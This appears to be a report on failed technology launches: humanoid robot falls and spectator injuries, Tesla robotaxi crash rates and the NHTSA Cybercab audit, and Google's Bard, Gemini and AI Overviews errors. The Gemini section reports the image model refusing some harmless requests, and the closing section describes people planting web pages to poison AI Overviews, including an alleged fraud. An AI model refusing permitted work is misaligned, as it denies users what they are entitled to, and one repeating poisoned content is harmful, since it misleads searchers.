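XPeng gave no technical cause for IRON's fall. Asia Business Daily's *Falling and Colliding* quotes the company's reply that the robot had walked normally several times and "only fell over once". One fall in several short walks would be a high rate for a 70-kilogram machine that is meant to interact with people. An XPeng vice president said the fall had eased suspicions that a human performer was behind IRON's movements, TechNode reported.

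AIdol and IRON both fell while raising an arm, which shifts a robot's weight. This may be a coincidence, and neither company named the movement as the cause. But the gesture was simple, and both companies could have rehearsed it.

### Qualcomm's "safe-collapse"

A 4NE1 robot built by Neura Robotics collapsed on stage at the Computex trade show in Taipei in June 2026. It had carried in a Qualcomm robot computer on a tray. Qualcomm (2026) had promoted this computer, the Dragonwing IQ10 reference design, as a way for robot makers to move "from prototype to production". A Qualcomm executive took the computer from the tray and held it up to applause. Seconds later the robot collapsed, and the executive spun out of the way.

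Qualcomm gave its "safe-collapse" explanation in a statement to Tom's Hardware on July 31. The company said that a brief communication glitch had triggered a fault and then a controlled shutdown designed to protect the robot's surroundings. It added that "the safety systems worked as intended". John's *This video of an AI robot collapsing mid-presentation gets funnier every time* reprints the statement word for word, so it does not independently confirm the claim.

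A wheeled robot that loses power usually stops where it is, but a standing humanoid falls over. A humanoid's designers therefore have good reason to program a safe-collapse, in which the robot sinks slowly to the ground within a small space.

The video doesn't match Qualcomm's description of a robot lowering itself to its knees. TechSpot and Tom's Hardware both describe a robot that folded backward. It may have started to kneel and then toppled, but that would mean the sequence ran and failed.

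Better evidence could settle the matter. The robot's log would show whether its software commanded the knees to bend after the fault or the motors lost power. A design document from before the event would show that the shutdown sequence already existed. The most convincing evidence would be a video of Neura putting another 4NE1 through the same shutdown ten times, with a dummy standing where the executive stood. Qualcomm's statement included no such evidence, and Qualcomm made only the robot's computer.

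Qualcomm also didn't say which communication link had failed. If the robot lost a wireless connection in a crowded hall, the venue was partly to blame, although factories can be crowded with radio signals too. If the connection between Qualcomm's computer and the robot's motors broke, the fault involved the product on the tray. Qualcomm had advertised the computer's "deterministic control", meaning commands take effect within a predictable time. IDC reported that the company was aiming for production deployment by September 2026.

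Stagehands calmly covered the robot with purple cloth and carried it off, which led some viewers to suspect that the company had expected the fall. The stagehands' response is weak evidence of that, because having people ready for a fall is a sensible precaution with any robot of that size.

### Beijing and Hangzhou

In August 2026, several humanoids malfunctioned in Beijing around the World Humanoid Robot Games and the World Robot Conference. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunctions and Crashes During Beijing Robotics Events*, another summary written by software, mentions robots that lost control, hit barriers, broke at the waist and thrashed about. It gives no cause beyond "technical failures".

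The best-known of these robots crashed during a practice sprint. Mullick (2026), in *Humanoid robot crashes after Beijing sprint*, identifies it as a Unitree H1 and reports that it veered off course. According to Open Magazine's *Robot Olympics, Human Problems*, it failed to slow down before the end of the track and hit a safety cushion. Landymore (2026), in *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We’ve Ever Seen*, describes what is probably the same crash, but says the robot hit a wall in a shower of sparks. Because these accounts disagree about what the robot hit, they are a poor basis for deciding why it didn't stop.

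The sprint should count against the robot less than a fall at a product presentation would, because it was a high-speed test, and a test is a good time to find out that a robot can't stop. The weightlifting event at the games was more worrying, because the organizers had put the judges' table where a falling robot could hit it. Open Magazine's *It came for the gold, found the judges instead* (2026) reports that a robot lost its balance and toppled onto the table.

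Unitree's H2-X failed a side flip and lost part of a leg during a live show in Hangzhou on October 22, one day after the company unveiled it for security and rescue work. Global Times describes a company video, released the day of the unveiling, in which the robot kicks in a car door, lifts the front of a vehicle and does a flip after jumping from a platform about four meters high. A company can keep filming until a stunt works, so the video is evidence that the robot managed these feats at least once, but viewers couldn't tell how many attempts had failed.

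### Spectators who were hurt

On February 3, 2026, three days after IRON's fall, a humanoid about 1.6 meters tall was performing in a shopping mall in Chengdu when it left its programmed path and moved toward the crowd. It collided with an elderly spectator in the front row, and both fell. *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (中国新闻周刊 [China Newsweek], 2026) reports that the spectator suffered soft-tissue bruising and that no barrier separated the robot from the audience. Asia Business Daily reports that witnesses told Chinese media the spectator had tried to get out of the way. The organizers stopped the show and removed the robot.

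The reports don't give the robot's maker or the reason it left its path. The cause might have been a software fault or an operator's mistake, and the audience needed protection from both. If spectators had been behind a rail several meters away, the robot could have left its path for any reason without hitting anyone.

Other shows put people just as close to the robots. In March 2026, a humanoid robot dancing in a mall in Shaanxi hit a child in the face with its arm, according to the OECD's *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* (2026). The next month, a robot at a university sports meet in Xi'an pulled a student into an unplanned hug. *Humanoid Robot Grabs Student in China, Fueling Public Demo Safety Concerns* (Ticong, 2026) reports no injury. On June 1, a robot in Xinjiang kicked a boy in the abdomen during a martial-arts routine. The AI Incident Database's *Incident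 1536* says that the robot was probably a Unitree G1, that there were no clear barriers, and that nobody had established the cause.

The worst reported injury happened on November 12, 2025, the day after AIdol's fall. A Unitree robot kicked a five-year-old girl in the face while she was visiting a science museum in Xiangyang with her kindergarten. She lost four teeth and needed three stitches. The museum said the operator had misjudged the safe distance. According to 羊城晚报 (Yangcheng Evening News), in *宇树机器人踢掉女孩牙齿，涉事方回应* (2026), the staff were still rehearsing and the exhibit had not yet opened to the public. The museum opened it a month later. It also promised a full review of safety risks. The company running the exhibit settled with the family in August 2026.

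The girl's injury became widely known only that August, nine months after it happened, while AIdol's fall was in the international news within days. Press coverage therefore seems a poor guide to how often robots hurt people.

A robot can also be dangerous after it loses its balance. Futurism reported on a February 2026 video in which a Unitree G1 kicked a man in the nose after he tried to stop it from tipping over. Eren Chen, who shared the video and says he works for another robot company, Booster Robotics, blamed training that teaches such robots to do whatever it takes to stand up again. If he is right, the kick was a side effect of a skill that worked well in training, where nobody was nearby.

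### Stage failures and readiness for sale

Falls on stage have not kept humanoids off the market. Unitree shipped more than 5,500 in 2025, more than any other company, according to Xinhua's *IPO, athletic feats and mass deployment show China's robot momentum* (2026). In September 2026, seven months after IRON's fall, XPENG (2026) announced that its production lines for the robot were running and that deliveries would begin in 2027. Going ahead may be reasonable, because a fall in January is weak evidence about a production model that customers will receive a year or more later. One fall also isn't enough to estimate how often even the same robot would fall in normal use.

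How much a failed demonstration shows about a product depends on the task. A failed side flip is little evidence against a robot that will carry boxes. But walking, waving and answering a call are routine tasks, and the companies had chosen the floor, the script and the moment. A system that fails at a routine task under those conditions will probably have more trouble in a customer's building. A successful demonstration is weaker evidence of how a system will perform for customers, because they won't follow the script.

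The companies' explanations often make the failures look more serious, because customers also have badly lit rooms and communication glitches. If Vitukhin and Qualcomm were right about the causes, then AIdol and the 4NE1 suffered product failures, at least in the versions shown on stage, and their makers would need to fix the problems before selling the robots for ordinary work.

Many humanoids already in use work as performers. China Newsweek cites an estimate that China's robot rental market was worth about 1 billion yuan in 2025 and would pass 10 billion in 2026. An amusement-park manager, whom the magazine calls Huang Nan, said that anyone who can afford a robot can enter the business and that a complete beginner can easily learn to work the remote control. Huang's park has four trained operators, posts a safety officer at every show and moves the crowd back before any large movement.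 But the industry has no common standard, so other parks can take fewer precautions.

The robots in Chengdu and Xinjiang were entertaining a crowd, which is the job people rent and buy such machines to do, so they failed in actual use and not just in a demo. Whether a robot is ready for that market depends on its balance and on whether the organizers have a barrier, a safe viewing distance and an operator who can stop the robot quickly.

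## Tesla's robotaxi and Cybercab launches, 2025 and 2026

In October 2016, Tesla published a video of a Model X driving itself from a house in California to the company's headquarters. The video opened with a message that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. In a 2022 deposition for a lawsuit over a fatal crash, Ashok Elluswamy, who now heads Tesla's AI work, testified that the car had followed a route the team had mapped in three dimensions beforehand, a method that customers' cars did not use. He said drivers had taken over during practice runs, and one car had hit a fence in Tesla's parking lot while the team was trying to show it parking itself. He also said Tesla had wanted to show what it could build, not what buyers could already get.

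Tesla's 2016 self-driving video showed only the run that worked, but when the company began offering rides in Austin almost nine years later, passengers filmed the trips themselves.

### The first rides in Austin

Tesla started its robotaxi service on Sunday, June 22, 2025, with about a dozen cars, each carrying a safety monitor, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). The cars were Model Y SUVs with ordinary controls. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reports in *U.S. regulators are circling after Tesla’s Robotaxi launch included unexpected behavior* that most of the passengers were investors, analysts and influencers whom Tesla had invited.

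Rob Maurer, a Tesla investor, filmed the robotaxi he was riding in as it hesitated at an intersection, entered a lane meant for oncoming traffic and crossed a double yellow line to reach a left-turn lane. Someone honked. Ed Niedermeyer, who has written a book about Tesla, posted a video of a robotaxi that braked hard after passing parked police cars that weren't in its way.

NHTSA contacted Tesla the next day to ask about the videos. A product liability lawyer told Fortune that this contact was not an investigation. The agency also noted that it does not approve new vehicle systems in advance. It had asked Tesla about the robotaxi program before the launch, and Tesla had reportedly requested that its answers be kept confidential.

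Invited riders are a biased sample. People who own Tesla shares or make a living from videos about the company have reasons to enjoy the ride and forgive mistakes. Dan Ives, an analyst at Wedbush, wrote after his ride that "this is the future", but his enthusiasm is poor evidence of what an ordinary passenger would think. Even an ordinary passenger can't judge from a few smooth trips how often a car makes a dangerous error. The bias matters less for the recordings, because a camera records a wrong turn no matter who holds it, and the most damaging video came from an investor. The sample also left out the pedestrians and other drivers who shared the risk.

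### What fourteen crashes can show

By February 2026, Tesla had reported 14 crashes to NHTSA in about eight months of service. *By Tesla’s own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse* (Gioino, 2026) made this number famous by estimating the crash rate. Tesla's cars had driven about 700,000 paid miles through November and probably about 800,000 by mid-January, which works out to one crash every 57,000 miles.

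Fourteen is a small number of crashes, so chance could have affected the count considerably. If crashes happen independently and at a steady rate, their count follows a Poisson distribution. With an average of 7.7 crashes, the probability of 14 or more is 2.5 percent, and with an average of 23.5, the probability of 14 or fewer is also 2.5 percent. Using those averages as limits gives a 95 percent range of one crash per 34,000 miles to one per 105,000.

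The mileage is also uncertain. Tesla reported paid miles, but some crashes happened with no passenger aboard, when the car may have been driving to a pickup. If a third of all driving was unpaid, the fleet drove 1.2 million miles and crashed once every 86,000 miles.

How bad the collision rate looks depends mostly on what it is compared with. TechRadar's *Tesla hails the arrival of its first Cybercab* (2026) gives two of Tesla's own benchmarks for human drivers, one for minor and one for major collisions, and the figures for Waymo, the market leader. Gioino adds an NHTSA estimate.

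| Comparison | Miles per crash | Crashes expected in 800,000 miles | Tesla's 14 as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo in Austin, all reported incidents | 124,000 | 6.4 | 2.2 |
| Human drivers, minor collisions (Tesla) | 229,000 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Human drivers (NHTSA) | 500,000 | 1.6 | 8.8 |
| Human drivers, major collisions (Tesla) | 699,000 | 1.1 | 12.2 |

The multiple of twelve is meaningless because it compares every robotaxi crash, however slight, with only the serious crashes of human drivers. The multiple of four, which made the headlines, has the same problem to a lesser degree, because operators of self-driving cars have to report contacts that most people would never mention. Of the five crashes Tesla reported from December and January, one was with a pole or tree at 1 mph, another with a fixed object at 2 mph and a third with a truck at 4 mph. If ten of the 14 crashes were too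 slight to count as minor collisions for a human, the remaining four would roughly match the benchmark.

Some of the crashes were more serious. In one, the car drove straight into a fixed object at 17 mph. Tesla first reported that a July 2025 crash caused only property damage, then revised its report to a minor injury with a hospital visit.

Other differences bias the comparison in both directions. The robotaxis drove in a city, where collisions are more frequent per mile than on highways, so the human benchmarks are too strict. But safety monitors rode in the cars and may have prevented crashes that the software alone would have had. Excluding the crashes that other drivers caused would make the comparison fairer only if the human figures excluded them too.

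Waymo is the best comparison of the four, because it operates in the same city under the same reporting rule. It had reported 51 incidents, and its cars had driven 6.3 million miles there with no one at the wheel. Tesla's incident rate was about twice Waymo's, with a 95 percent range of roughly 1.2 to 3.9 times. The estimate is rough because Waymo's mileage and incidents don't cover exactly the same months, but it suggests that Tesla's cars really did crash more often.

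### The newest figures

Tesla began removing the safety monitors on January 22, 2026. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter article critical of Tesla, counts 43 robotaxi crashes in the federal data through September, 19 with a monitor aboard and 24 without. Three of the crashes injured someone, and two of those sent someone to the hospital.

The driverless cars covered nearly 2 million miles in that time, or about one crash per 83,000 miles, with a 95 percent range of 56,000 to 130,000. That is no worse than the earlier rate with monitors, and it may be better. Motorhead argues that safety has been getting worse because driverless crashes rose from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September. Chance alone would rarely produce such a jump, but the fleet was growing fast. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed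 a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) cites a count of about 26 active cars in Austin, Dallas and Houston around June. By September, the same monitoring site counted more than 200 driverless cars, though it covered more cities and may have used a different definition. Tesla would have to publish monthly mileage to show whether crashes per mile had increased.

A remote operator was driving in five of the 43 crashes. Typically the car had stopped or got stuck, and an employee then took over and hit something, such as a metal fence at 8 mph or a tree stump at 2 mph. Remote interventions that went well would not be in a crash report, which is why, as Electrek observes, every intervention in the reports ended in a collision. The rate of crashes per intervention is unknown because Tesla doesn't disclose how often its operators step in.

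The five crashes show that Tesla's fallback has its own risks, including delays in the connection and a limited view of the road. Waymo's remote staff give advice that the car can reject. According to Waymo, its one tool for moving a stuck car remotely works at only 2 mph, and the company has never used it outside training.

More worryingly, Electrek reports that a robotaxi in Austin hit a metal chain stretched across a parking lot entrance in September 2025, and that another did the same in Dallas eight months later. Thin chains are hard for cameras to detect, and two cases are limited evidence. But the main advantage of starting small is that the company can fix a fault before it affects more cars, and Tesla apparently had not fixed this one.

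### The Cybercab and self-certification

Tesla launched the Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, in Austin on September 3, 2026. According to Claims Journal, the company held the launch event without reporters or a livestream, and the details came from influencers it had invited. Tesla had registered 45 Cybercabs in Texas just before the launch, and its robotaxi fleet in the state had 420 vehicles, mostly Model Ys.

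In the United States, no federal agency approves a car before it goes on sale. The manufacturer certifies that the car meets all applicable Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and NHTSA can check afterward. A company may not issue a certificate if, with reasonable care, it would have reason to know that it is false or misleading in an important respect.

The government wrote many of the standards for cars with drivers, so they are hard to apply to the Cybercab. One requires a foot control for the brakes, and another requires turn signals that switch off when the steering wheel turns back. Tesla could argue that such rules don't apply to a car that no human drives.

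A company can instead ask NHTSA for an exemption. In 2022 Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, first tried to certify its car, which has no steering wheel, according to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026). NHTSA opened an investigation, and after a standoff of about two years Zoox agreed to apply for an exemption. It received one in July 2026, but the law limits it to 2,500 vehicles a year. Tesla wants to build Cybercabs by the million, far more than that limit would allow. Tesla had not applied for an exemption when it launched.

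Tesla also had reason to expect the rules to change. NHTSA is revising eight standards, including those on brake pedals and mirrors. On an earnings call before the launch, Tesla's engineering chief, Lars Moravy, said the company had been open with the agency for years about its plans and felt it had "a partner there". But when NHTSA announced the audit, it stressed that existing standards remain in force until it finishes the revision.

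### The federal audit

On launch day, NHTSA opened an audit covering an estimated 1,000 Cybercabs. *Federal regulators are investigating Musk's new steering-wheel-free Cybercabs a day after launch* (Condon, 2026) explains that the agency investigates only certifications that it thinks may break the rules. The audit is therefore a sign that NHTSA doubts the Cybercab's compliance.

A week later the agency sent 21 requests that Tesla had to answer under oath. NHTSA's *Special Order Directed to Tesla, Inc* (2026) asks which standards Tesla considers inapplicable and why, and how Tesla established that the car met the others, whether by physical test, simulation or analysis. It also requests any evidence that the car does not comply, even from tests that Tesla regards as invalid.

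Several requests concern temporary controls. Tesla's test Cybercabs have steering wheels and pedals. If Tesla certified the car with the controls attached and then removed them, it may have broken a separate rule against disabling required safety equipment. Tesla faces civil penalties of up to $139 million if it doesn't answer the requests fully and truthfully.

Tesla's response was originally due on September 30. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the company asked for eight more weeks and got until October 30. Tesla responded, but the public version of its answer is one sentence declaring the entire file confidential business information. NHTSA had announced no finding when Rivers wrote on November 6, and the Cybercabs were still carrying passengers later that month.

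The audit's result will be weak evidence of how well the Cybercab drives, because the requests mostly concern equipment and no federal standard tests the driving skill of software. Tesla could pass even if its software drives into chains, or fail because the car lacks a brake pedal that nobody in it would have used.

Crash reports are more relevant to that question, but there are few of them. Loynds reports that four of the eight Cybercab crashes in the press count involved driverless cars, all in Austin. The other four involved test cars with a person supervising. One crash, at 5 mph in Austin, sent someone to the hospital with a minor injury. Others were trivial, such as hitting a pothole at 5 mph.

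### Tesla's case and the critics' case

Tesla can fairly describe its approach as a staged rollout. It began with a dozen cars, kept a monitor in each for seven months and entered Houston and Dallas with a handful of vehicles. As of July 2026 it still had a person in the car on faster routes. Tesla launched the Cybercab with a few dozen cars and an 11 p.m. curfew and, according to NHTSA, planned to expand gradually. Most of the robotaxi crashes happened at low speed, and the descriptions Tesla released in May mostly put other drivers at fault. A company that waited for a perfect record in private testing would learn less and delay any safety benefit from self-driving cars.

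The critics' best argument is that outsiders could not check Tesla's safety claims while the company kept its crash descriptions secret. Dan O'Dowd, who runs a group that campaigns against unsafe software, was right about this, but he also told Fortune that Tesla was "terrified of the public learning how defective its software is". His guess about the motive was probably wrong for most of the crashes, since the May descriptions favored Tesla.

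Critics also object to Tesla's reliance on cameras, since Waymo and Zoox add radar and lidar. Federal investigators are examining crashes in fog, glare and other poor visibility that involved the partial self-driving software in Tesla's ordinary cars. One of these crashes killed a pedestrian. *‘A Storm of Cybercabs’* (Condon, 2026) lists two more investigations, one into cars that ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road and one into late crash reports. The robotaxis use a modified version of that software, and Maurer's video shows the same kind of wrong-lane error. According to Loynds, Tesla has nonetheless dropped the curfew and now offers rides around the clock.

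### Who could have held the release

| Step | Who decided | What the public could see beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025: first rides, with monitors | Tesla | Promotional material; confidential answers to NHTSA |
| January 2026: first rides without monitors | Tesla | Crash counts and basic data, but no descriptions |
| September 2026: Cybercab service | Tesla, with NHTSA able to act afterward | Crash descriptions, but not the basis for the certification |
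| Planned for the end of 2026: sales to customers | Tesla, unless NHTSA intervenes | One sentence of its answer to the audit |

Tesla has published no numerical criterion for any of these steps, though it may have strict internal requirements. Waymo, by contrast, has published the criteria it uses. State governments can also delay a release. California, for example, has not given Tesla the permits it would need for paid driverless rides.

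Removing the monitors required the strongest evidence, and the robotaxis' own record could not have provided it. By Tesla's benchmark, a human driver has a major collision about every 699,000 miles. At that rate, only about one would be expected in the fleet's 800,000 miles. To be 95 percent confident that the robotaxis did at least as well, Tesla would have needed about 2.1 million miles with no major collision (three times the benchmark, since e⁻³ ≈ 0.05), and even those miles would have been driven with monitors in the cars.

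Tesla also had a great deal of data from customers who use its partial self-driving software, and in 2025 it reported that they had one crash per 6.36 million miles. But those customers are supposed to watch the road and take over when needed, so the figure measures the software and an attentive driver together. The most important thing the public doesn't know about these launches is how Tesla decided from that evidence that the cars could drive with nobody in the driver's seat.

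The planned sales will make a mistake harder to reverse. Tesla can order its own fleet off the road within hours, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Safety Agency Sets Oct. 30 Deadline for Tesla Cybercab Answers* (2026) reports that the company hopes to deliver the first Cybercabs to customers by the end of the year. If NHTSA later finds that the car doesn't comply, customers will own some of the affected cars, and Tesla won't be able to fix the lack of a brake pedal with a software update.

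## Google's Bard demonstration and AI Overviews launch, 2023 and 2024

Google can change or withdraw its AI products within hours, unlike a carmaker. It had to do so twice in 2024, after its image generator drew Black Nazi soldiers and its search engine recommended putting glue on pizza. In 2023, a false sentence in an advertisement for Bard had embarrassed the company.

### The telescope error in Bard's advertisement

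Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on February 6, 2023, and advertised it on Twitter. In the ad, a user asked which discoveries from the James Webb Space Telescope they could tell a nine-year-old about (Olson, 2023, *Google's AI new chatbot made a $100B mistake in a demo ad*). Bard answered that the telescope had taken the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system. But the Very Large Telescope in Chile took the first such image in 2004 (Fortune, 2023), 17 years before Webb's launch.

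The astrophysicist Grant Tremblay spotted the mistake, according to Quartz. Reuters reported it just before Google showed more of Bard at an event in Paris on Wednesday. That day, shares of Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell by as much as 9 percent, and the company lost $100 billion in market value. The Paris event also contributed to the fall. Coulter and Bensinger report in *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad* that it disappointed investors, who worried that Google was losing ground to Microsoft. Microsoft had presented a chatbot for its own search engine the day before.

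Google said the mistake showed the importance of rigorous testing, which it was starting that week with outside testers. But the answer in the advertisement was fixed, so one employee could have caught the error in a few minutes by looking up the claim, without testing the model.

Several reports describe Google's hurry to answer ChatGPT. Information Age reports that Google executives had described the chatbot as a "code red" for their search business. Quartz, summarizing an investigation by Wired, reports that the company gave its team 100 days to build a competitor. Sissie Hsiao, who led the work, said the request was for "quality over speed, but fast". *Google's scramble to catch up to ChatGPT* (O'Brien, 2023) described the haste five days before Google announced Bard, so it was not an explanation invented after the error. None of these accounts explains who checked the advertisement,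 or whether anyone did.

In December 2023, Google promoted its new model, Gemini, with a video in which it seemed to watch a person's drawings and hand movements and talk about them live. Google later acknowledged that it had given Gemini still images from the footage and written prompts. It disclosed in the video's description that it had reduced the delays and shortened the answers. Gemini did produce answers, but not in the fluent spoken conversation shown. Viewers could not have worked out from the video how Google had made it, whereas anyone could look up Bard's telescope claim.

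### A correction that spread too far

In early February 2024, Google let users of the Gemini app, formerly Bard, create images of people. Gizmodo (2024) reports that users soon shared pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings and complained that the app refused to draw white people. Google paused all images of people on February 22, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*. The next day, Google senior vice president Raghavan (2024) explained what had happened in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*.

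Early prototypes of the image generator had produced racial stereotypes, according to Android Authority's summary of the Wired investigation. To prevent this, Google tuned the feature to show a range of people when a user asked for, for example, football players. This is reasonable when the request leaves people's appearance open, but the tuning also affected requests whose wording or historical setting determined it, such as those for a white veterinarian or a soldier in Nazi Germany. Separately, the model became more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

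If testers had tried only football players and dog walkers, the correction would have seemed to work. To find the side effect, they also needed to test requests that the correction should leave alone, and to score the two kinds of request separately. Raghavan did not describe any tests from before the launch. He also did not say whether Google had changed the model or was rewriting users' requests before the model received them, so outsiders can't tell how hard it would have been to limit the correction.

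Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the results "completely unacceptable" in a note to staff that NPR (2024) reviewed. He promised better launch processes, evaluations and red teaming. Less than three months later, Google launched AI Overviews, a much bigger product.

### AI Overviews and the pages behind them

AI Overviews puts an AI-written summary above the ordinary search results. Google tested it with volunteers for a year, as Search Generative Experience, before launching it in the United States in May 2024. Search Engine Land's *Google rolls out AI Overviews in US with more countries coming soon* reports that Google expected to reach hundreds of millions of people within a week and more than a billion by the end of the year. 9to5Google (2024) noticed that overviews seemed less common than during the trial, so Google may have become more selective about when to show them.

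Within days of the launch, users were sharing overviews that recommended eating rocks and using glue to keep cheese on pizza. In *AI Overviews*, a post on Google's blog, the company's head of search, Liz Reid, explained the errors. A chatbot without web access answers from what it learned in training, but for an overview, Google's search engine finds relevant pages and a Gemini model summarizes them. Reid wrote that Google had designed the feature "to only show information that is backed up by top web results".

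This makes the model less likely to invent an answer, but doesn't help if the page is wrong or meant as a joke. Before the screenshots spread, almost nobody had asked Google how many rocks to eat, and few serious pages discussed it. Reid called this a *data void*, a topic with little good information online. One of the few relevant pages was a satirical article that a geological software company had republished, and the overview summarized it faithfully. The glue suggestion came from an old forum post, according to PPC Land. In a few other cases, the model misread a correct page.

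Ordinary search can also put a joke at the top of the results, but a reader who opens the page will probably notice the joking tone, which the summary left out.

The question of how many rocks to eat contains a false assumption, and Google already knew that its search features could mishandle such questions. Its older *featured snippets*, short extracts from web pages, had answered a question about when Snoopy assassinated Abraham Lincoln with the date of Lincoln's death, as Google recounted in a post on information literacy. During the trial of AI answers, the company also worked on responses that seemed to confirm a false assumption in the question, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Rolls Out Updates To The Search Generative Experience Including Algorithm Improvements* (2023).

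Reid said Google had tested AI Overviews extensively before the launch, with red teaming, samples of typical searches and trials on a share of real search traffic. She reported that the overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets, but gave no figure for either. A sample of typical searches will contain few rare questions, and after the launch some users began typing nonsense to provoke more errors. Some of the worst screenshots, including ones about smoking during pregnancy, were fake, so the number of viral examples is a poor measure of how often the overviews were wrong.

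Google kept AI Overviews and made more than a dozen changes. The company improved its detection of nonsensical questions and relied less on satire and on forum posts and other user-written content that could mislead. It also stopped showing overviews for some searches where they weren't helping, and added restrictions for health searches.

*Google AI Overviews For No Search Results & Typos* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that AI Overviews now often appear when Google finds no matching pages or suspects a typing error. This doesn't necessarily mean the 2024 fault has returned, since the overview may only point out that the search looks like random typing.

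### How accurate the overviews are now

In the best-known measurement, the AI company Oumi tested the overviews for the New York Times using SimpleQA, OpenAI's collection of difficult factual questions with known answers. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, the Miami Herald's reprint of the Times article, reports that 85 percent of the answers were correct in October 2025 and 91 percent in February 2026, after Google had moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. One wrong answer gave 1987 instead of 1986 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum.

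Google objected that some of the benchmark's answers were wrong, that one AI had graded another, and that people don't search for the things it asks about, according to *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (The Deep View, 2026). Oumi replied in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) that Gemini models' scores change by no more than about three percentage points on a corrected version of the test that Google built. Oumi also had people check some of the grading, though the one sample it describes contained only 25 overviews. Google's complaint about the questions is more convincing, because ordinary searches are probably easier than SimpleQA. Overviews may therefore be wrong less than 9 percent of the time in normal use.

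Oumi also checked whether the cited pages supported what the overviews said. Only 39 percent of the overviews were both correct and fully supported. On 158 questions that Oumi could compare across the two models, the share of answers that were correct but contained an unsupported claim rose from 37 to 56 percent. The sample is small, but an increase this large suggests that the answers became harder for readers to verify even as they improved.

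Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) used a more realistic set of searches in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, submitting 55,393 trending queries in March and April 2026. Overviews appeared for 13.7 percent of all queries, but for 64.7 percent of those phrased as questions. The researchers split the overviews into 98,020 claims and found that the cited pages failed to support 11 percent. Most of the unsupported claims didn't appear in the cited pages, but cited pages contradicted 2.7 percent of all claims.

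The researchers couldn't read social-media pages, and some weather pages had changed by the time they checked them. If the social-media pages supported every claim they might have supported, the rate would fall to about 5.3 percent. Xu and colleagues measured whether overviews were faithful to their sources, not whether they were true, so an overview that recommended glue because a forum post did would have counted as faithful.

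Health answers look worse in *Does the Citation Matter?*, a September 2026 study by Agnoli, Barna and colleagues. They submitted 3,611 health questions to Google from an OpenAI benchmark with grading criteria written by physicians. For 2,065 of the resulting AI Overviews, the criteria included a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2 percent of those overviews made such a claim.

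These results don't show that a fifth of all health overviews are dangerous, because the physicians had chosen mistakes they expected, an AI model did the grading, and the questions were longer than most searches. In emergencies, the overviews recommended care with suitable urgency 94.9 percent of the time. They lost most of their points for omissions. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), an earlier audit of 1,508 searches about babies and pregnancy, found a similar weakness. According to Agnoli and colleagues, the vast majority of the overviews in that audit omitted basic medical safeguards.

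| Measurement | Date | Result | Would it catch a falsehood copied faithfully from a bad page? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to SimpleQA questions (Webb) | February 2026 | 91% | Yes, in the main answer |
| Claims that cited pages support (Xu and colleagues) | March–April 2026 | 89% | No |
| Cited health statements that the pages support (Agnoli and colleagues) | September 2026 | About 57% | No |
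| Health overviews with a claim physicians wanted to avoid (Agnoli and colleagues) | September 2026 | 22.2% of those with such a criterion | Yes, if the physicians had listed it |

Xu and colleagues found that cited pages supported 94.8 percent of health claims, compared with 57 percent in the later study by Agnoli and colleagues. But the higher figure comes from only 74 overviews on trending topics, while the later study used long, often complicated questions and a different method of checking. The gap is therefore not good evidence that the overviews got worse between spring and fall.

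All these results predate November 2026, when Google moved to a version of Gemini 4 in Search (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews*). Google published new documentation that month on how it checks responses before showing them.

### Is a low rate of bad answers good enough?

In her 2024 post, Reid reported a content policy violation on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with an overview, and argued that some errors are inevitable with billions of searches a day. If overviews appeared on a billion different queries a day, Google's rate would mean fewer than 143 violations a day, which would be a very good record for harmful, obscene or similarly unacceptable content. The rate leaves out factual errors that break no content policy, such as a wrong date for a museum. It also counts each query once, even if a million people saw the answer.

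There is a reasonable case for accepting some errors. Every large reference work contains mistakes, and both the mistakes and the benefits grow with the number of readers. Overviews should be compared with what people would otherwise have found, which might be a misleading web page. The popularity of Google's Gemini app is little evidence of whether searchers accept the errors, because people choose to open the app, while overviews appear in search by default. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Google is starting to win the AI race* (2026) reports that Gemini had 900 million regular users, and *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) reports that OpenAI declared its own "code red" over Gemini in December 2025.

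The error totals reported in the press are weak evidence against AI Overviews. The Times article's estimate of tens of millions of wrong answers an hour applies the 9 percent error rate to all of Google's 5 trillion yearly searches, as if each one produced an overview. *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day* (Chandler, 2026) gives about half that total. If overviews appeared on only 13.7 percent of searches, as in the sample of trending queries, the same error rate would produce about 170 million wrong answers a day. Neither percentage comes from a representative sample of searches, and most of the errors could be trivial.

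An average error rate is a poor guide because some errors matter far more than others, and people can cause them deliberately. The BBC podcaster Thomas Germain published a blog post that named him the winner of an invented hot-dog-eating championship. A day later, Google listed him first among tech journalists who excel at eating hot dogs. Google dismissed most such examples as unrealistic searches. But Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women*, reports an FBI case in which a man allegedly used manipulated overviews to pose as a professional football player. He and a partner allegedly took $1.3 million from dozens of women. His victims had reason to search for his name, but errors in those searches would barely affect an average.

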